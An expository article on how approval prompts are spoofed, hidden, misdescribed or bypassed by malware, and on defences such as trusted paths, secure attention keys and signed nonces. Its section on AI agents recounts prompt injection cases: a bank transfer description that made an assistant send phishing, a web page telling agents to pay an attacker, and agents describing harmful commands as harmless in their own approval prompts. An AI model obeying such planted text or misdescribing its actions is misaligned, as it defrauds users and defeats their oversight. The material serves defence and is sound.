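# Spoofed approval prompts and authenticated approval channels

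## Approval prompts and what a person has to trust

An approval prompt is a request for a person's permission to carry out an action, which proceeds only if the person agrees. Phones and computers display such prompts for logins, payments and software installations. AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions for someone, now display them before sending money or deleting files. The prompt keeps the decision with a person even when the software that started the action is faulty or malicious. For that to work, the person must be able to tell that the request came from the system that will carry out the action, and that system must be able to verify that the person agreed to exactly that action.

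A person who owes Alice 500 euros sees a window on their laptop with the words "Pay 500 euros to Alice?" and two buttons, Approve and Cancel. They press Approve. The program that started the payment, perhaps a bookkeeping program or an AI agent working through a list of bills, is the *requesting process*. Security engineers have to allow for the possibility that it is malicious. The *controlling system* is the trusted component that blocks an action until a person approves it and then carries it out. In this example, it is the bank's servers, which move the money only after the approval arrives. For a software installation, it is usually the operating system.

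### Four steps from request to action

Between the request and the transfer of money, the approval passes through four steps, and different components are responsible for each.

1. **The request appears.** The bank sends the details of the pending payment to its app on the laptop. The app turns the amount and the payee into text, the operating system places the window, and the graphics hardware lights the screen. If any of these components replaces another payee's name with "Alice", the person agrees to a payment that does not exist.
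2. **The person answers.** The touchpad reports a press to the operating system, which works out which window lay under the pointer and delivers the click to the bank's app. The person's decision reaches the bank only through this chain.
3. **A component records or signs the answer.** The app, or a security chip in the device, turns the click into a message that the bank can check. The record also serves as evidence later. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a scheme for purchases by AI agents, creates records that can show what information each participant received if someone disputes a transaction, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026).
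4. **The action runs.** The bank's servers match the answer to the pending payment and transfer the money. If the answer contains only the word "approved", with no amount or payee, the servers could attach it to a different payment.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) locates the failures of agent approvals in what the person sees, what the person's device signs, and what executes afterwards. Separately, software may be able to press the approval button with no person present. The paper lists this among an attacker's possible capabilities and calls an approval that can be given this way "answerable".

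The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security guarantee to hold. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards agency, includes hardware, firmware (the low-level software built into devices) and ordinary software. For the payment to Alice, the trusted computing base consists of the laptop's processor, firmware, screen and touchpad, the operating system, the graphics driver, the bank's app and the bank's servers. "Trusted" here means that the person must rely on these parts, whether or not they deserve trust. A fault in any one of them can undo the guarantee, so designers try to keep the trusted computing base small and the requesting process outside it.

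### Why any program can imitate a system prompt

A screen is a grid of coloured dots. When the operating system gives a program a window, the program can set the colour of every dot inside it. A genuine prompt is also a pattern of coloured dots, so a program can reproduce it, down to the typeface, the padlock icon and the bank's logo. A full-screen window gives the program control of the whole grid, including the corners where the person expects the clock and the taskbar. The dots don't show which program coloured them, so a person cannot detect an exact copy by looking, however carefully.

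Password thieves used this fact against Microsoft Windows. Their programs displayed an imitation of the login screen and captured whatever the user typed. A *spoofed prompt* for the payment to Alice could collect the person's PIN in the same way, and the program behind it could then use the PIN to approve a payment of its own. Spoofing is one of several deceptions, since a genuine window can also carry a false description. A person facing a spoofed window lacks a *trusted path*, a link to the controlling system that other software cannot imitate, read or alter.

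The bank also has difficulty telling whether a click came from a person, because it receives the click as data, and data from a program can look the same as data from a finger on a touchpad. Operating systems even let software generate clicks, because people who cannot use a mouse depend on this feature.

### Three strengths of attacker

How much damage a forger can do depends on where the forger's code runs.

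A **web page or document** has the least power. A trustworthy browser or document reader confines it to a fixed area, where it can draw a picture of the bank's prompt. The page or document cannot read or cover the bank's real window or press its buttons, so the attack succeeds only if the person believes the picture is the real prompt.

An **ordinary program on an honest operating system** (an operating system that still works as designed) can open windows anywhere, including over other windows. It can usually read the person's files, and on many systems it can also watch the screen or generate clicks. But the operating system still prevents the program from modifying it, so a prompt that the operating system draws and protects can remain reliable, provided the person can recognise it.

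An attacker with **full control of the machine** can run code inside the operating system or beneath it. That code can change what the screen shows after the bank's app has drawn it, and change key presses before the app receives them. The laptop can then display "500 euros to Alice" while it sends the bank an order for 5,000 euros to a stranger. No check that the laptop runs on itself can rule out this attack. Protection has to come from something outside the attacker's control, such as a phone or a separate card reader.

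A claim that an approval prompt is secure therefore means little until its designer states which attacker it withstands. Two recent designs for AI agents assume different attackers. In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) assumes the attacker fully controls the agent, including every byte it writes to the screen. The attacker does not control the mediator, a separate program that intercepts the agent's actions and draws the approval prompt, and Weng excludes attacks that break through the core of the operating system. This attacker is close to an ordinary program running on an uncompromised operating system. Kodathala and colleagues assume the attacker also controls the computer on which the agent runs, so they trust a gateway on a different machine and the user's phone.

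Whether a safeguard helps depends on what the attacker controls. A passkey is a secret key that a device keeps for logging in to one service. It works well against a fake web page because its signatures are valid only for the service that registered it. In the model of Kodathala and colleagues, however, a passkey stored on the agent's own computer provides no independent check, because the attacker already controls everything on that computer. Neither design offers protection to a person who sees a truthful prompt and approves a harmful action anyway.

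### AI agents and prompt injection

An AI agent consists of a language model connected to tools, which are functions that send email, edit files, run commands or move money. The model reads a goal from its user, picks a tool, reads the result and picks the next tool, often for many steps without supervision. It acts with the user's authority, so a mistake has the same effect as if the user had made it. Developers therefore make many agents pause for approval before consequential actions. Kodathala and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems rely on some form of approval while the agent runs.

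Mistakes are one reason for the pause, and *prompt injection* is another. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it reads as text in the same context, and it may treat a sentence in that material as an instruction, so an attacker who can get text in front of the agent can try to steer it. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test in which their security firm sent a customer of the digital bank Bunq 0.02 euros with instructions in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant read the description and delivered a personalised phishing message, without the attacker needing access to the customer's phone.

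Criminals have tried this outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a website that posed as documentation for a programming library and told visiting agents to buy a 3 dollar licence key by sending cryptocurrency to the attacker. The security company Zscaler tested its own agent on the site with 26 language models, and the agent made the payment when using four of them.

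Newer models resist the familiar attacks much better. The Decoder reported in *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and that attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts on a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. These figures depend heavily on which attacks the testers try. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) used a set of simulated tasks called AgentDojo. In one task, a user asks an agent to refund a friend who overpaid for dinner. AgentDojo's own attack, a message in the friend's payment that claims to come from the user, worked on none of the models across ten tasks. Every model acted most often on another type of text, which included a plain request in the friend's name to send the refund to a sister instead.

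*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues informally that an agent cannot always tell a real approval from a forged one. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay only if the approval is real, but it has no evidence that would tell it so. Ignoring all such statements would block legitimate refunds, and accepting them all would let forged approvals through. The paper's experiments support this argument. An automated attack that manipulated this kind of context succeeded against an email assistant 96.7% of the time, while a fixed set of attacks had succeeded less than 1% of the time. The argument concerns an agent that must decide from what it has read, so giving the agent access to a reliable record of approvals would weaken the argument.

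The best case for asking a person is that they may have the missing evidence. For example, the user knows whether Alice is owed 500 euros. A fixed rule outside the model can also help. In *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), two Claude models operated a cryptocurrency wallet in 20 short trials. Both ignored a forged invoice but proposed a deposit to a fraudulent service they had found in planted documentation. A list of permitted recipients, which the models could not change, stopped the deposit.

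Prompt injection also changes the ranking of attackers. A web page's author normally has the least power of the three, but once an agent follows the page's instructions, the author can use a program that runs with the user's authority. In many coding agents, that program also writes the approval prompt. The user then reads the agent's own summary of the action, as Weng points out, and an agent influenced by an attacker can describe a harmful command as harmless.

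### Digests, signatures and nonces

Many of the safeguards against these attackers rest on three tools from cryptography.

A *digest* is a short fingerprint of some data. The widely used function SHA-256 accepts an input of any length and returns 256 bits, which programmers usually write as 64 letters and digits. The same input always gives the same digest, but even similar inputs, such as "500 euros to Alice" and "5000 euros to Alice", give digests with no visible relation. Different inputs with the same digest must exist, but nobody knows a practical way to find a pair. A digest can therefore stand for one exact payment, as long as everyone writes the payment in the same form, because "500" and "500.00" mean the same amount but have different digests. A digest alone is not evidence that anyone approved the payment, because anyone who knows the payment details can compute it.

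A *digital signature* links the digest to a person, or more exactly to a device. The device creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives the bank the public key, which anyone can use to verify signatures but not, in practice, to make them. To sign, the device combines the private key with the digest to produce a number that only the holder of that key can feasibly produce. The bank computes a digest from its own copy of the payment and uses the public key to check the number against it. If an attacker changes the amount or the payee on the way, the digests differ and the check fails.

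One gap remains. A valid signature on "500 euros to Alice" stays valid tomorrow, and an attacker who copied it could submit it again. The bank closes this gap with a *nonce*, a random value that it uses once. It generates a fresh nonce *n* for each pending payment and requires a signature on both together:

signature = Sign(private key, H(500 euros, Alice, *n*))

Here H is the digest function. The bank accepts the signature only if *n* belongs to a payment that is still awaiting approval, and then marks *n* as used. A second copy of the same approval fails, and so does an approval from last week, because its nonce belongs to a different payment. Banks can add an expiry time so that unanswered requests do not stay open.

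These tools connect the signed answer to the action that runs, but they don't protect the first step, when the request appears. A draft published in July 2026 through the IETF, the organisation behind many internet standards, describes software that displays "approve invoice, $1.00" while the digest commits the signer to an $82,000 transfer. The bank's check succeeds because the signature covers the digest, not what the screen shows. Kodathala and colleagues note that passkeys have the same limit, because the device signs the data it receives without displaying it, and the person sees whatever the page shows.

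## Five ways an approval can be falsified

An attacker can falsify an approval for the payment to Alice by falsifying the answer to just one of five questions, without defeating every safeguard between the person and the bank. The questions are: who is asking, who answered, what is asked, on whose behalf, and what ran. Each involves a different deception.

| Deception | Question | The payment to Alice |
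|---|---|---|
| Invented prompt | Who is asking? | A program draws a copy of the bank's window and collects the PIN. |
| Covered prompt, or answer from software | Who answered? | The bank's real window opens, but a program hides it and lures the person into pressing Approve, or presses the button itself. |
| Misdescribed action | What is asked? | The bank's real window shows "500 euros to Alice" for a payment of 5,000 euros to a stranger. |
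| Someone else's request | On whose behalf? | The window is real and its text is true, but a thief started the payment and the person takes it for their own. |
| Exchanged action | What ran? | The person approves 500 euros to Alice, and a program changes the payee before the transfer. |

The table sorts attacks by the false belief they create, so one technique can appear in more than one row. For example, a window laid over another may be a fake prompt or may hide a genuine one. Real attacks often use several deceptions, one after another.

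### Invented prompts

Login spoofing is the classic case, and it needs only a shared computer. Someone logs in with their own account, starts a program that draws a login screen, and walks away. The next user thinks the machine is free and types a name and password into the program. Kicksecure's *Login Spoofing*, part of the documentation for a security-focused version of Linux, describes a variant for machines on which several accounts use separate text screens. A malicious account pretends to have logged out and displays a fake login screen. Malware that controls the graphical desktop can also block the switch to a text screen and draw an imitation of one, so that the person believes they have left the compromised desktop. Kicksecure adds that an attacker doesn't need these tricks if the person's only account also has administrator rights, because malware in that account can capture the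 password directly.

Answering an invented prompt approves nothing by itself, because the bank is not waiting for an answer to it. The forger gains only the password or PIN that the person types.

Current Mac malware routinely collects passwords in this way. macOS asks for the account password during ordinary work, so a password window surprises nobody. In 2026 Microsoft described a campaign by Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency. Its members posed as recruiters, arranged a technical interview, and told the candidate to install a Zoom update. The fake update opened a password dialog that Microsoft calls "visually indistinguishable" from a legitimate one. After the victim typed the password, a second program displayed a message that the update was complete, so the victim had less reason to wonder what the password was for.

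The security company Group-IB analyzed another piece of malware, ClickLock Stealer, which had targeted at least 100 victims in 33 countries since May 2026. The attack probably starts on a web page that tells visitors to paste a command into the Mac's Terminal to prove they are human. It then proceeds as follows.

1. The malware opens a dialog with the victim's real username and an Apple icon that it has downloaded.
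2. When the victim enters a password, the malware checks it with macOS's own directory service. A wrong password produces an "Incorrect password" alert, and the dialog returns.
3. A correct password goes to the attacker through the messaging service Telegram.
4. If the victim presses Cancel, the malware arranges to start again at the next login. From then on it closes every visible application about five times a second, for up to 83 hours, until the fake dialog is the only thing on the screen that still works.

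A cautious user who suspects a window might type a wrong password on purpose, expecting only the real system to reject it. This test fails against ClickLock, which checks the password with the directory service and rejects a wrong one just as macOS would. CrashStealer, a program disguised as Apple's crash reporter, also rejects wrong passwords. Xhaflaire (2026), in *CrashStealer*, traced it from an early sample in May to active use by July.

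Other malware families vary the details. The dialog in Netskope's *macOS ClickFix Campaign* (2026) has no way to close it and loads its icons from the victim's own copy of macOS. In the Center for Internet Security's *MacSync Stealer Campaign Impacting U.S. SLTT macOS Users*, the fake window reads "Required Application Helper. Please enter password for continue." A careful reader might notice the bad grammar, but correct grammar doesn't show that a window is genuine. Trend Micro's 2025 investigation of the widespread Atomic Stealer (AMOS) also found that it captured passwords through a prompt, and in 2026 Sophos listed repeated password prompts among that malware's recurring behaviours. User studies of fake windows also suggest that people are poor at telling a copy from the original.

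### Covered prompts and answers from software

In this case, the bank's own window opens, and the bank is waiting for an answer. The attacker has to get Approve pressed without the user deciding to approve.

Clickjacking tricks the person into clicking the real approval button. A malicious web page loads a genuine page from another site within it, makes that page transparent or covers part of it, and places something tempting where the real button is. *Clickjacking* (Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2012) describes an attack on a PayPal payment window in which the attacker covers the payee and the amount with other information but leaves the "Pay" button exposed. PayPal receives a real click from the right person, who has not seen the actual payee or amount.

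Huang and colleagues trace such attacks to three things people take for granted when they click: the button and its surroundings are fully visible, the pointer on the screen is where the click will land, and the screen stays unchanged long enough for them to take it in. People need a few hundred milliseconds to react to a change, so an attacker can break the last condition by asking for a double-click on a harmless button and moving the real one under the pointer between the two clicks. An "Are you sure?" window does not reliably help, because the same timing trick can get the victim to click through both.

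To break the condition on the pointer, the researchers built a page that hid the real pointer and drew a false one some distance away. The page played a loud video advertisement with a "skip this ad" link. When people used the false pointer to click the link, the real pointer clicked Allow on a request for their webcam. This attack succeeded 43% of the time. Another, which exposed private data and email, succeeded 47% of the time, and one that revealed the identity of an anonymous visitor succeeded 98% of the time. The experiments, which also tested a defence, involved 2,064 people recruited online. Browsers have changed a lot since 2012, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's risk on the web, but the three conditions apply to any screen that programs share.

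*TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to hide a genuine Android permission prompt without an overlay. Android lets an app choose the animation with which a new screen appears. A malicious app can open the prompt with an animation that keeps it practically invisible, so a person who seems to be tapping on a game is actually tapping on the prompt. Existing defences missed the attack because they looked for overlays. In a user study, all 20 participants failed to notice at least one version of it. Of 99,705 apps from Google's Play Store, 76.3% were vulnerable, though the researchers found no sign that anyone was using the technique. Android has since had other flaws of this type. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48634* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists one in versions 14 to 16 that came from a missing permission check.

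An easier method for criminals is to have software press the button. An app with access to Android's accessibility services can read the screen and perform taps. According to Zimperium's *Android Bankers* (2026), which covers four families of banking malware aimed at more than 800 apps, the malware typically gets the victim to grant this one permission. It then covers the screen with a picture that does not respond to touch and, behind it, approves the remaining permission prompts itself, including those for contacts and text messages. Two of the families later display a full-screen "Android Update" graphic while they authorise transactions.

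Sapphire Sleet's malware did without the button as well. macOS records permissions in a protected database that ordinary programs cannot open. Microsoft found that the malware directed Finder, Apple's file browser, which has access, to rename the folder that holds the database. The malware could then copy the file, add an entry marking a permission as granted by the user, and put the file back. No prompt appeared because the database already listed the permission as granted.

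Recording someone's PIN is a related attack, but it doesn't falsify an approval by itself. ThreatFabric describes Android malware called Manic that puts a transparent overlay on the number keys of a real banking app, records each tap, and passes it to the key below. The person sees the real app, makes their own decision, and gets the result they wanted, so none of the five questions has a false answer at that moment. The falsification comes later, when software enters the recorded PIN.

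### Genuine prompts with a false description

A prompt can come from the right system, in plain view, and still contain a false statement. wts.dev's *Can You Really Trust That Permission Pop-Up On macOS?* documents such a flaw, which Apple fixed in May 2025. Any program could make macOS display a genuine macOS permission prompt naming a second program, and macOS would give the permission to a third.

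A program asks for a permission by sending a message to the macOS component that manages permissions. For one type of request, the message had two separate fields identifying the program. macOS took the name shown in the prompt from one field and the program to be granted access from the other, without checking that they matched. Malware could wait until the user opened Apple's Voice Memos, then request the microphone in Voice Memos' name. The user would see a real macOS prompt at a plausible moment and have no way to tell that clicking Allow would give access to another program. The attack worked only for some permissions, including the camera and microphone, and the user still had to agree. Apple fixed the flaw in macOS Sequoia 15.5 and confirmed that the two older versions still receiving updates would stay vulnerable.

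This case belongs here because the prompt's text was false. The action was "give program C the microphone", but the window described a different action. The case could also fit under "on whose behalf?", since the false part concerned which program would benefit.

Some genuine prompts can misdescribe a request because, by design, the requesting app supplies part of the text. When a Mac app asks for access to files, macOS displays a reason written by the app's developer. Xhaflaire found that CrashStealer's developers described their request as "for system administration". Misdescription also enabled the costly 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, in which staff approved what their screens showed as a routine transfer. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers reported misleading approval dialogs in released AI agents.

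### True prompts for someone else's request

After showing a fake password window, ClickLock separately asks macOS for the key that the Chrome browser uses to encrypt saved passwords. macOS responds with a genuine prompt that accurately describes the access requested, which is to Chrome's entry in the Keychain, Apple's store of passwords and keys. But the request comes from malware, and a person who uses Chrome every day can easily think of an innocent reason for it.

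The same thing happens with logins when a thief uses a stolen password to start a login elsewhere and the real service asks the account's owner to confirm it. In all such cases, the person answers the request believing that they, or a program they trust, started it. The attacker relies on coincidence or habit and does not need to forge or alter anything on the screen.

### Actions exchanged after approval

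The last way to falsify an approval is to change the action after the person has answered a truthful prompt. Mysk's *CVE-2026-28910* (2026) reports that an attacker who persuaded a Mac user to run a program and drag a particular file could replace the executable code inside an app the user had already installed and trusted, including background programs from Chrome or the design tool Figma. The user's decision to trust Chrome then covered code that did not come from Google. macOS notified the user that it had prevented the change, although the change had gone through. Apple fixed the vulnerability in macOS 26.4.

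This differs from misdescription in timing. In a misdescription, the window shows "Alice" while the pending payment is already set to go to a stranger. In an exchange, the window shows "Alice" and the payment is still going to Alice when the person presses Approve, but the payee changes a second later. The two need different remedies, because even an accurate description cannot protect against a later change.

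### What one cure leaves open

Suppose the bank wants to protect the payment to Alice and adds one safeguard at a time.

It first shows its prompt in a part of the screen that no other program can draw on or cover, and teaches customers to trust only that area. A fake window elsewhere won't fool a customer who remembers this. The measure would not have prevented the macOS permission flaw, because the misleading window was Apple's own. Software may also still be able to press the prompt's button.

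So the bank requires a fingerprint on a sensor that software cannot operate. This tells the bank that a person was present, but not what that person had read. If the screen shows "500 euros to Alice" when the actual transfer is 5,000 euros to a stranger, the customer will give a fingerprint as readily as they clicked before.

The bank then has its servers write the description from the payment they hold, and makes sure that no program on the laptop can alter the text on its way to the screen. The prompt now shows the stranger's name. But suppose Alice is dishonest, and her malware on the laptop submits a second payment of 500 euros to her a minute after the first. The new prompt is accurate, but the customer assumes that the first attempt failed, approves again, and pays twice. A nonce does not prevent this, because the second payment has its own fresh nonce and receives its own valid approval.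 It would help to add a line to the prompt stating that the customer paid Alice the same sum a minute ago.

By contrast, a signature over the amount, the payee and the nonce stops anyone from changing the payee after approval. Used alone, though, it does not protect against a fake window that collects the PIN, if the PIN is all a thief needs to start a payment and have it properly signed.

Software updates raise the same difficulty, as the blog post *The Untrusted Path* (2011) pointed out. Some systems reserve a key combination that only the operating system can receive, so that a password typed afterwards goes to the real system. This protects the password but does not help much if malware calls up the standard update mechanism, because the real system then asks for the password and grants the privileges to the malware. The post therefore recommends combining the reserved key before every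 such authorisation, a very clear statement of what will change, and privileges that let the update touch only the named application. These measures correspond closely to who is asking, what is asked and what ran. Its author knew of no system at the time that had combined them properly.

### Cases at the edge

A person may misunderstand a prompt that is true and fully visible. Huang and colleagues exclude this from clickjacking, giving the example of a Facebook "Like" button surrounded by pictures from a charity. The visitor means to press the button but wrongly thinks this endorses the charity. The five-way classification also leaves such errors out, though some cases are hard to classify. If the customer knows two people called Alice and the bank's window gives only a first name, the text is accurate but useless for the decision. A workable test is whether a careful reader could have learned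 from the prompt the fact that would have changed their answer. A customer who skipped an account number in the prompt made a mistake, but if the bank left the number out, the description failed, whether or not anyone intended to deceive.

Someone may also approve a harmful action knowing exactly what it is. If a fraudster convinces a customer over the phone that Alice needs bail money, the customer will read the prompt correctly and press Approve. All five answers are true, because the fraudster lied over the phone and not through the prompt. Coercion can produce a similar result. While the genuine Keychain prompt is open, ClickLock closes almost every other application five times a second, for up to 34 days. Some victims may well suspect the request and allow it anyway to get their computer back. Better authentication of the prompt would not change their answer, but limiting what programs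 may do to one another would.

Attackers sometimes bypass the approval. The flaw Mysk reported also gave access to files on the desktop after the user chose "Don't Allow". The operating system failed to enforce the refusal, even though nobody was deceived about the question or the answer.

A malicious operating system can carry out all five deceptions at once. The harm depends on which component is the controlling system. If it is the operating system, as is usual for software installations, the prompt gives no protection, because a malicious system can install any software without showing a prompt. The payment to Alice is safer, because the bank can refuse to move the money until an approval arrives by a route the laptop does not control.

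## Telling a genuine prompt from a copy on one screen

A malicious program on an uncompromised operating system can draw a perfect copy of a prompt, but it cannot change the operating system's record of which program owns each window. The difficulty is getting that information to the person through a screen and keyboard that the malicious program also uses.

### The Orange Book's definition

The standard term for a solution is *trusted path*, which comes from the Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's 1980s criteria for grading secure computers. *Trusted path mechanism for an operating system* (Johri and Luckenbaugh, 1990), an IBM patent, restates the Orange Book's definition of a trusted path as a direct line between someone at a terminal and the trusted computing base. Only the person or the trusted computing base can open the line, and untrusted software cannot imitate it.

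According to the patent application *Method for executing trusted-path commands* (2005), the Orange Book required a trusted path in every system ranked B2 or above. The application says the path has to protect the screen as well as the keyboard, because an untrusted program could remove suspicious entries from a log of recent activity before showing it to an administrator.

The definition requires the operating system to keep other programs away from the keys and the window, and the person to recognise the resulting prompt as genuine. A trustworthy operating system can meet the first requirement, but no operating system can enforce the second.

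### A key that no program receives

The operating system receives every key press before any program does, so it can reserve a key or key combination for itself. A malicious program can copy any window, but it cannot intercept this *secure attention key* or stop the operating system from reacting to it.

Johri and Luckenbaugh's patent describes the mechanism for Unix-type systems, in which a terminal (a screen and keyboard) may serve one user after another. When someone presses the key, the following happens.

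1. The keyboard driver, the part of the operating system that first receives key presses, recognises the key and raises an alarm signal.
2. The signal terminates every program running in that terminal's session. A fake login screen ends here, along with everything else.
3. The operating system withdraws access to the terminal from all other programs except *init*, the trusted program that starts the others. It also deletes the records through which a program that had opened the terminal earlier could go on using it.
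4. Init starts a *trusted shell*, a program for typing commands, and gives it access to the terminal.
5. The user does the sensitive work, such as changing a password, and leaves the trusted shell. Init then starts an ordinary one.

The third step deals with programs that survive the second step because they belong to a different session but are still connected to the keyboard. The patent also allows for a combination of several keys. In that case, the driver holds back the first key until the rest arrive or a short time runs out, so that a program can't see the first key, guess what is coming and display an imitation of the trusted shell.

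On AIX, IBM's version of Unix, the secure attention key is Ctrl-X followed by Ctrl-R. IBM's *Using the Secure Attention Key* tells users to press it at the login screen. If a new login screen appears, the path is secure. If the trusted shell appears, the earlier login screen was an unauthorised program that may have been trying to steal the password. According to the patent, init checks what kind of program the key has just stopped. If it was the real login program, init starts another copy, and if it was a program belonging to a logged-in user, init starts the trusted shell. Someone who leaves a fake login screen running on a shared computer is still logged in under their own account, so pressing the key brings up the trusted shell. IBM advises the victim to look up who is using the terminal and then log off.

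The key also stops legitimate work. In one of the patent's examples, a user is running a spreadsheet and a database program with a malicious program attached, and pressing the key terminates all three. That is acceptable at login, when nothing is open yet, but few people would interrupt their work this way to check a payment.

Linux took longer to offer anything dependable. The *Secure Programming for Linux and Unix HOWTO*, an older guide, says that standard Linux systems had no trusted path even for logging in, and calls the Linux secure attention key immature and poorly supported. The default combination, Alt+SysRq+K, does not meet the formal security criteria. Version 257 of systemd, the software that starts and manages many Linux systems, added a newer combination, Ctrl+Alt+Shift+Esc, which may need support from the desktop in use.

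On Windows the combination is Ctrl+Alt+Delete. According to *The Untrusted Path*, Windows XP required it before login. Later versions use it to reach the task manager and the password-change window. Windows moves the screen and keyboard to a separate area that the user's programs cannot enter, then moves them back afterwards. It doesn't terminate those programs, so pressing the combination takes a second or two and loses no work.

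### Prompts that arrive unasked

A secure attention key suits logins because people know when they are about to log in. Approval prompts usually appear while the user is doing something else. A customer who sees "Pay 500 euros to Alice?" while reading email had no reason to press the key beforehand. The Orange Book's definition also allows the trusted computing base to open the trusted path, but a window that the operating system opens unasked looks the same to the user as one opened by a malicious program.

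Microsoft engineers Schutz, Thomlinson and Field (2011) patented a way around this problem. *Secure prompting*, filed in 2005, splits the prompt into an announcement and a question.

1. A program asks Windows to display a prompt. Windows intercepts the request, even from an older program that was written without this scheme in mind.
2. Windows holds the prompt back and shows a small balloon with the text "There is a message on the secure desktop."
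3. The user presses Ctrl+Alt+Delete, and Windows switches to the protected area, the *secure desktop*.
4. The real prompt appears there. Windows checks that the answer came through the driver of a physical device, such as a keyboard or fingerprint reader, and not from software.
5. The program that asked gets back only a result, such as a status code or a digest of the password.

Any program can forge the balloon, but there is little point, because a user who believes it presses the key and finds no message waiting. The balloon appears without the user requesting it, but the user doesn't make any decision or enter any secret in it.

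This works only if people refuse to answer any prompt that appears without the key press. *The Untrusted Path* argues for the same rule whenever someone authorises a change, but notes some practical problems. When an administrator manages a remote computer over a network, their own operating system catches the key press, and there is no obvious way to send an unforgeable one to the remote machine. The same key also has to lead to several parts of the system, such as the login program and the update manager, and the user must be sure of reaching the right one. An AI agent that asks for permission dozens of times a day would add another problem, because an extra key press each time is likely to hasten approval fatigue.

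### What the secure desktop protects

Windows uses a secure desktop for administrator prompts, but in its usual configuration it doesn't require the key press. When a program tries to install software or change a system setting, User Account Control (UAC) automatically switches to the secure desktop and displays the prompt over a dimmed picture of the previous screen. An administrator normally just clicks Yes, while anyone else has to enter an administrator's name and password.

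"Desktop" here means a separate group of windows with its own keyboard and mouse input. Schutz and colleagues explain that the separation is needed because programs sharing the ordinary desktop have very little protection from one another, so one can record what the user types into another or dismiss its warnings. Windows creates the secure desktop when the computer starts and allows only the core of the operating system to access it. In the patent's design, a program on the ordinary desktop cannot read a password typed on the secure desktop, cover the prompt, change its text or press Yes.

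Showing a UAC prompt on a separate desktop doesn't let users verify which desktop they are looking at. The patent relies on visual differences between the two desktops and on the user seeing the screen switch. But a malicious program can imitate the usual switch by taking a screenshot, darkening it, drawing a UAC window in the middle and showing the result full-screen.

A fake prompt gains the forger only what the user types into it, so a system that asks for clicks where possible gives forgers less to steal than one that routinely asks for passwords. Windows also has an optional policy that makes people press Ctrl+Alt+Delete before they enter credentials, which restores a step that a fake prompt cannot imitate.

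### Marks that a copy lacks

If nobody presses a key, the genuine window needs a visible feature that a copy cannot have. The Linux guide discusses identifying the real login program by a running pattern on the keyboard's Num Lock, Caps Lock and Scroll Lock lights. The idea failed because Linux let ordinary users change the lights too.

A *secret image* is harder to reproduce. The user picks a picture when setting up the account or computer, and the genuine window displays it from then on. A forger who has never seen the picture cannot include it. Bank of America, ING Direct, Vanguard and Yahoo adopted versions of this for their websites in the 2000s. At the banks, the customer typed a username on one page, saw the picture on the next, and was supposed to type the password only if the picture was the right one.

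A fake bank site can get the picture by passing the victim's username to the real bank, then display it to the victim. If the bank asks a security question first, the fake site relays that too. On a single computer, a program that can read the screen can copy the picture the first time it appears, unless the operating system shows it only where other programs cannot capture it, such as on a secure desktop.

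In 2002, Ye and Smith proposed marking the browser's own windows with a coloured border that keeps switching style in step with a small reference window, which the browser also controls. A web page can draw a border but cannot detect when to switch its style. If each change is a random choice between two styles, the page will match *k* changes in a row by chance with probability 1/2^*k*, which is about one in a thousand after ten changes. But the user has to watch long enough to see a mismatch, and a program with access to the screen could read the reference window and copy each change a fraction of a second later instead of relying on chance.

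Dhamija and Tygar's *Dynamic Security Skins* (2005) combined a secret picture with a changing one. The browser's password window displays a photograph the user has chosen, which shows that the window comes from the browser and not from a web page. To identify the website, the browser and the site's server each compute an abstract pattern from a secret they share for that login. The browser displays its pattern, the server puts its own into the page, and the user checks that they match. A forger cannot reuse an old pattern because the next login produces a different one. The user has only one photograph to remember, and people can easily compare two pictures side by side.

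Qubes OS, an operating system built for security, divides the computer into compartments, each a simulated computer, so someone can keep banking in one and casual browsing in another. Each compartment has a colour, and a trusted part of the system draws a frame in that colour around each of the compartment's windows. Programs inside a compartment can't alter the frame. By default, they also can't take over the whole screen, where they could draw imitation frames of any colour. A program in the red compartment can still draw a picture of a green-framed window inside its own window, but a red frame surrounds the picture. The colour identifies only the compartment, so if malware gets into the banking compartment, its windows have the same frame as the bank's app.

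Browsers use position to mark a permission prompt as genuine. A web page cannot draw on the strip that contains the address bar, so a prompt that overlaps this strip must come from the browser. Attackers responded with *picture-in-picture*, in which the page displays an imitation of an entire browser window, including the strip and a reassuring address. *Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2012) cites an experiment by Jackson and colleagues in which people trusted such windows. The protection also works only against web pages, because an ordinary program can draw a complete imitation browser anywhere on the screen.

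### What people do with the marks

All of these marks require the person to look for them and stop if they are missing. Three experiments show how often people do so.

In *Why Phishing Works*, Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006) showed 22 university students and staff 19 websites and asked which were fake. Seven were genuine, nine were copies of real phishing sites, and three were fakes the researchers had built. Participants knew that some sites were fake, and their only task was to find them. On average they judged 11.6 sites correctly, while random guessing would average 9.5.

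The most convincing fake copied the Bank of the West's home page at an address spelled with two v's in place of the w. It fooled 20 of the 22 participants, including a customer of the bank with expert knowledge of security who checked all the browser's indicators. Two participants cited an animated bear on the page as a reason to trust it, because they thought copying it would have been a lot of work. A fake PayPal site that drew its own address bar, status bar and security indicators fooled 81%. Those it fooled rated their confidence at 4.5 out of 5 on average.

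The five participants who judged the sites only by what was on the page, and never looked at the browser's own controls, got the five lowest scores. A mark in the browser's strip is useless to people like them, however well the browser protects it. Participants also mistook genuine sites for fakes, as 77% did with a plain login page from the broker E*Trade.

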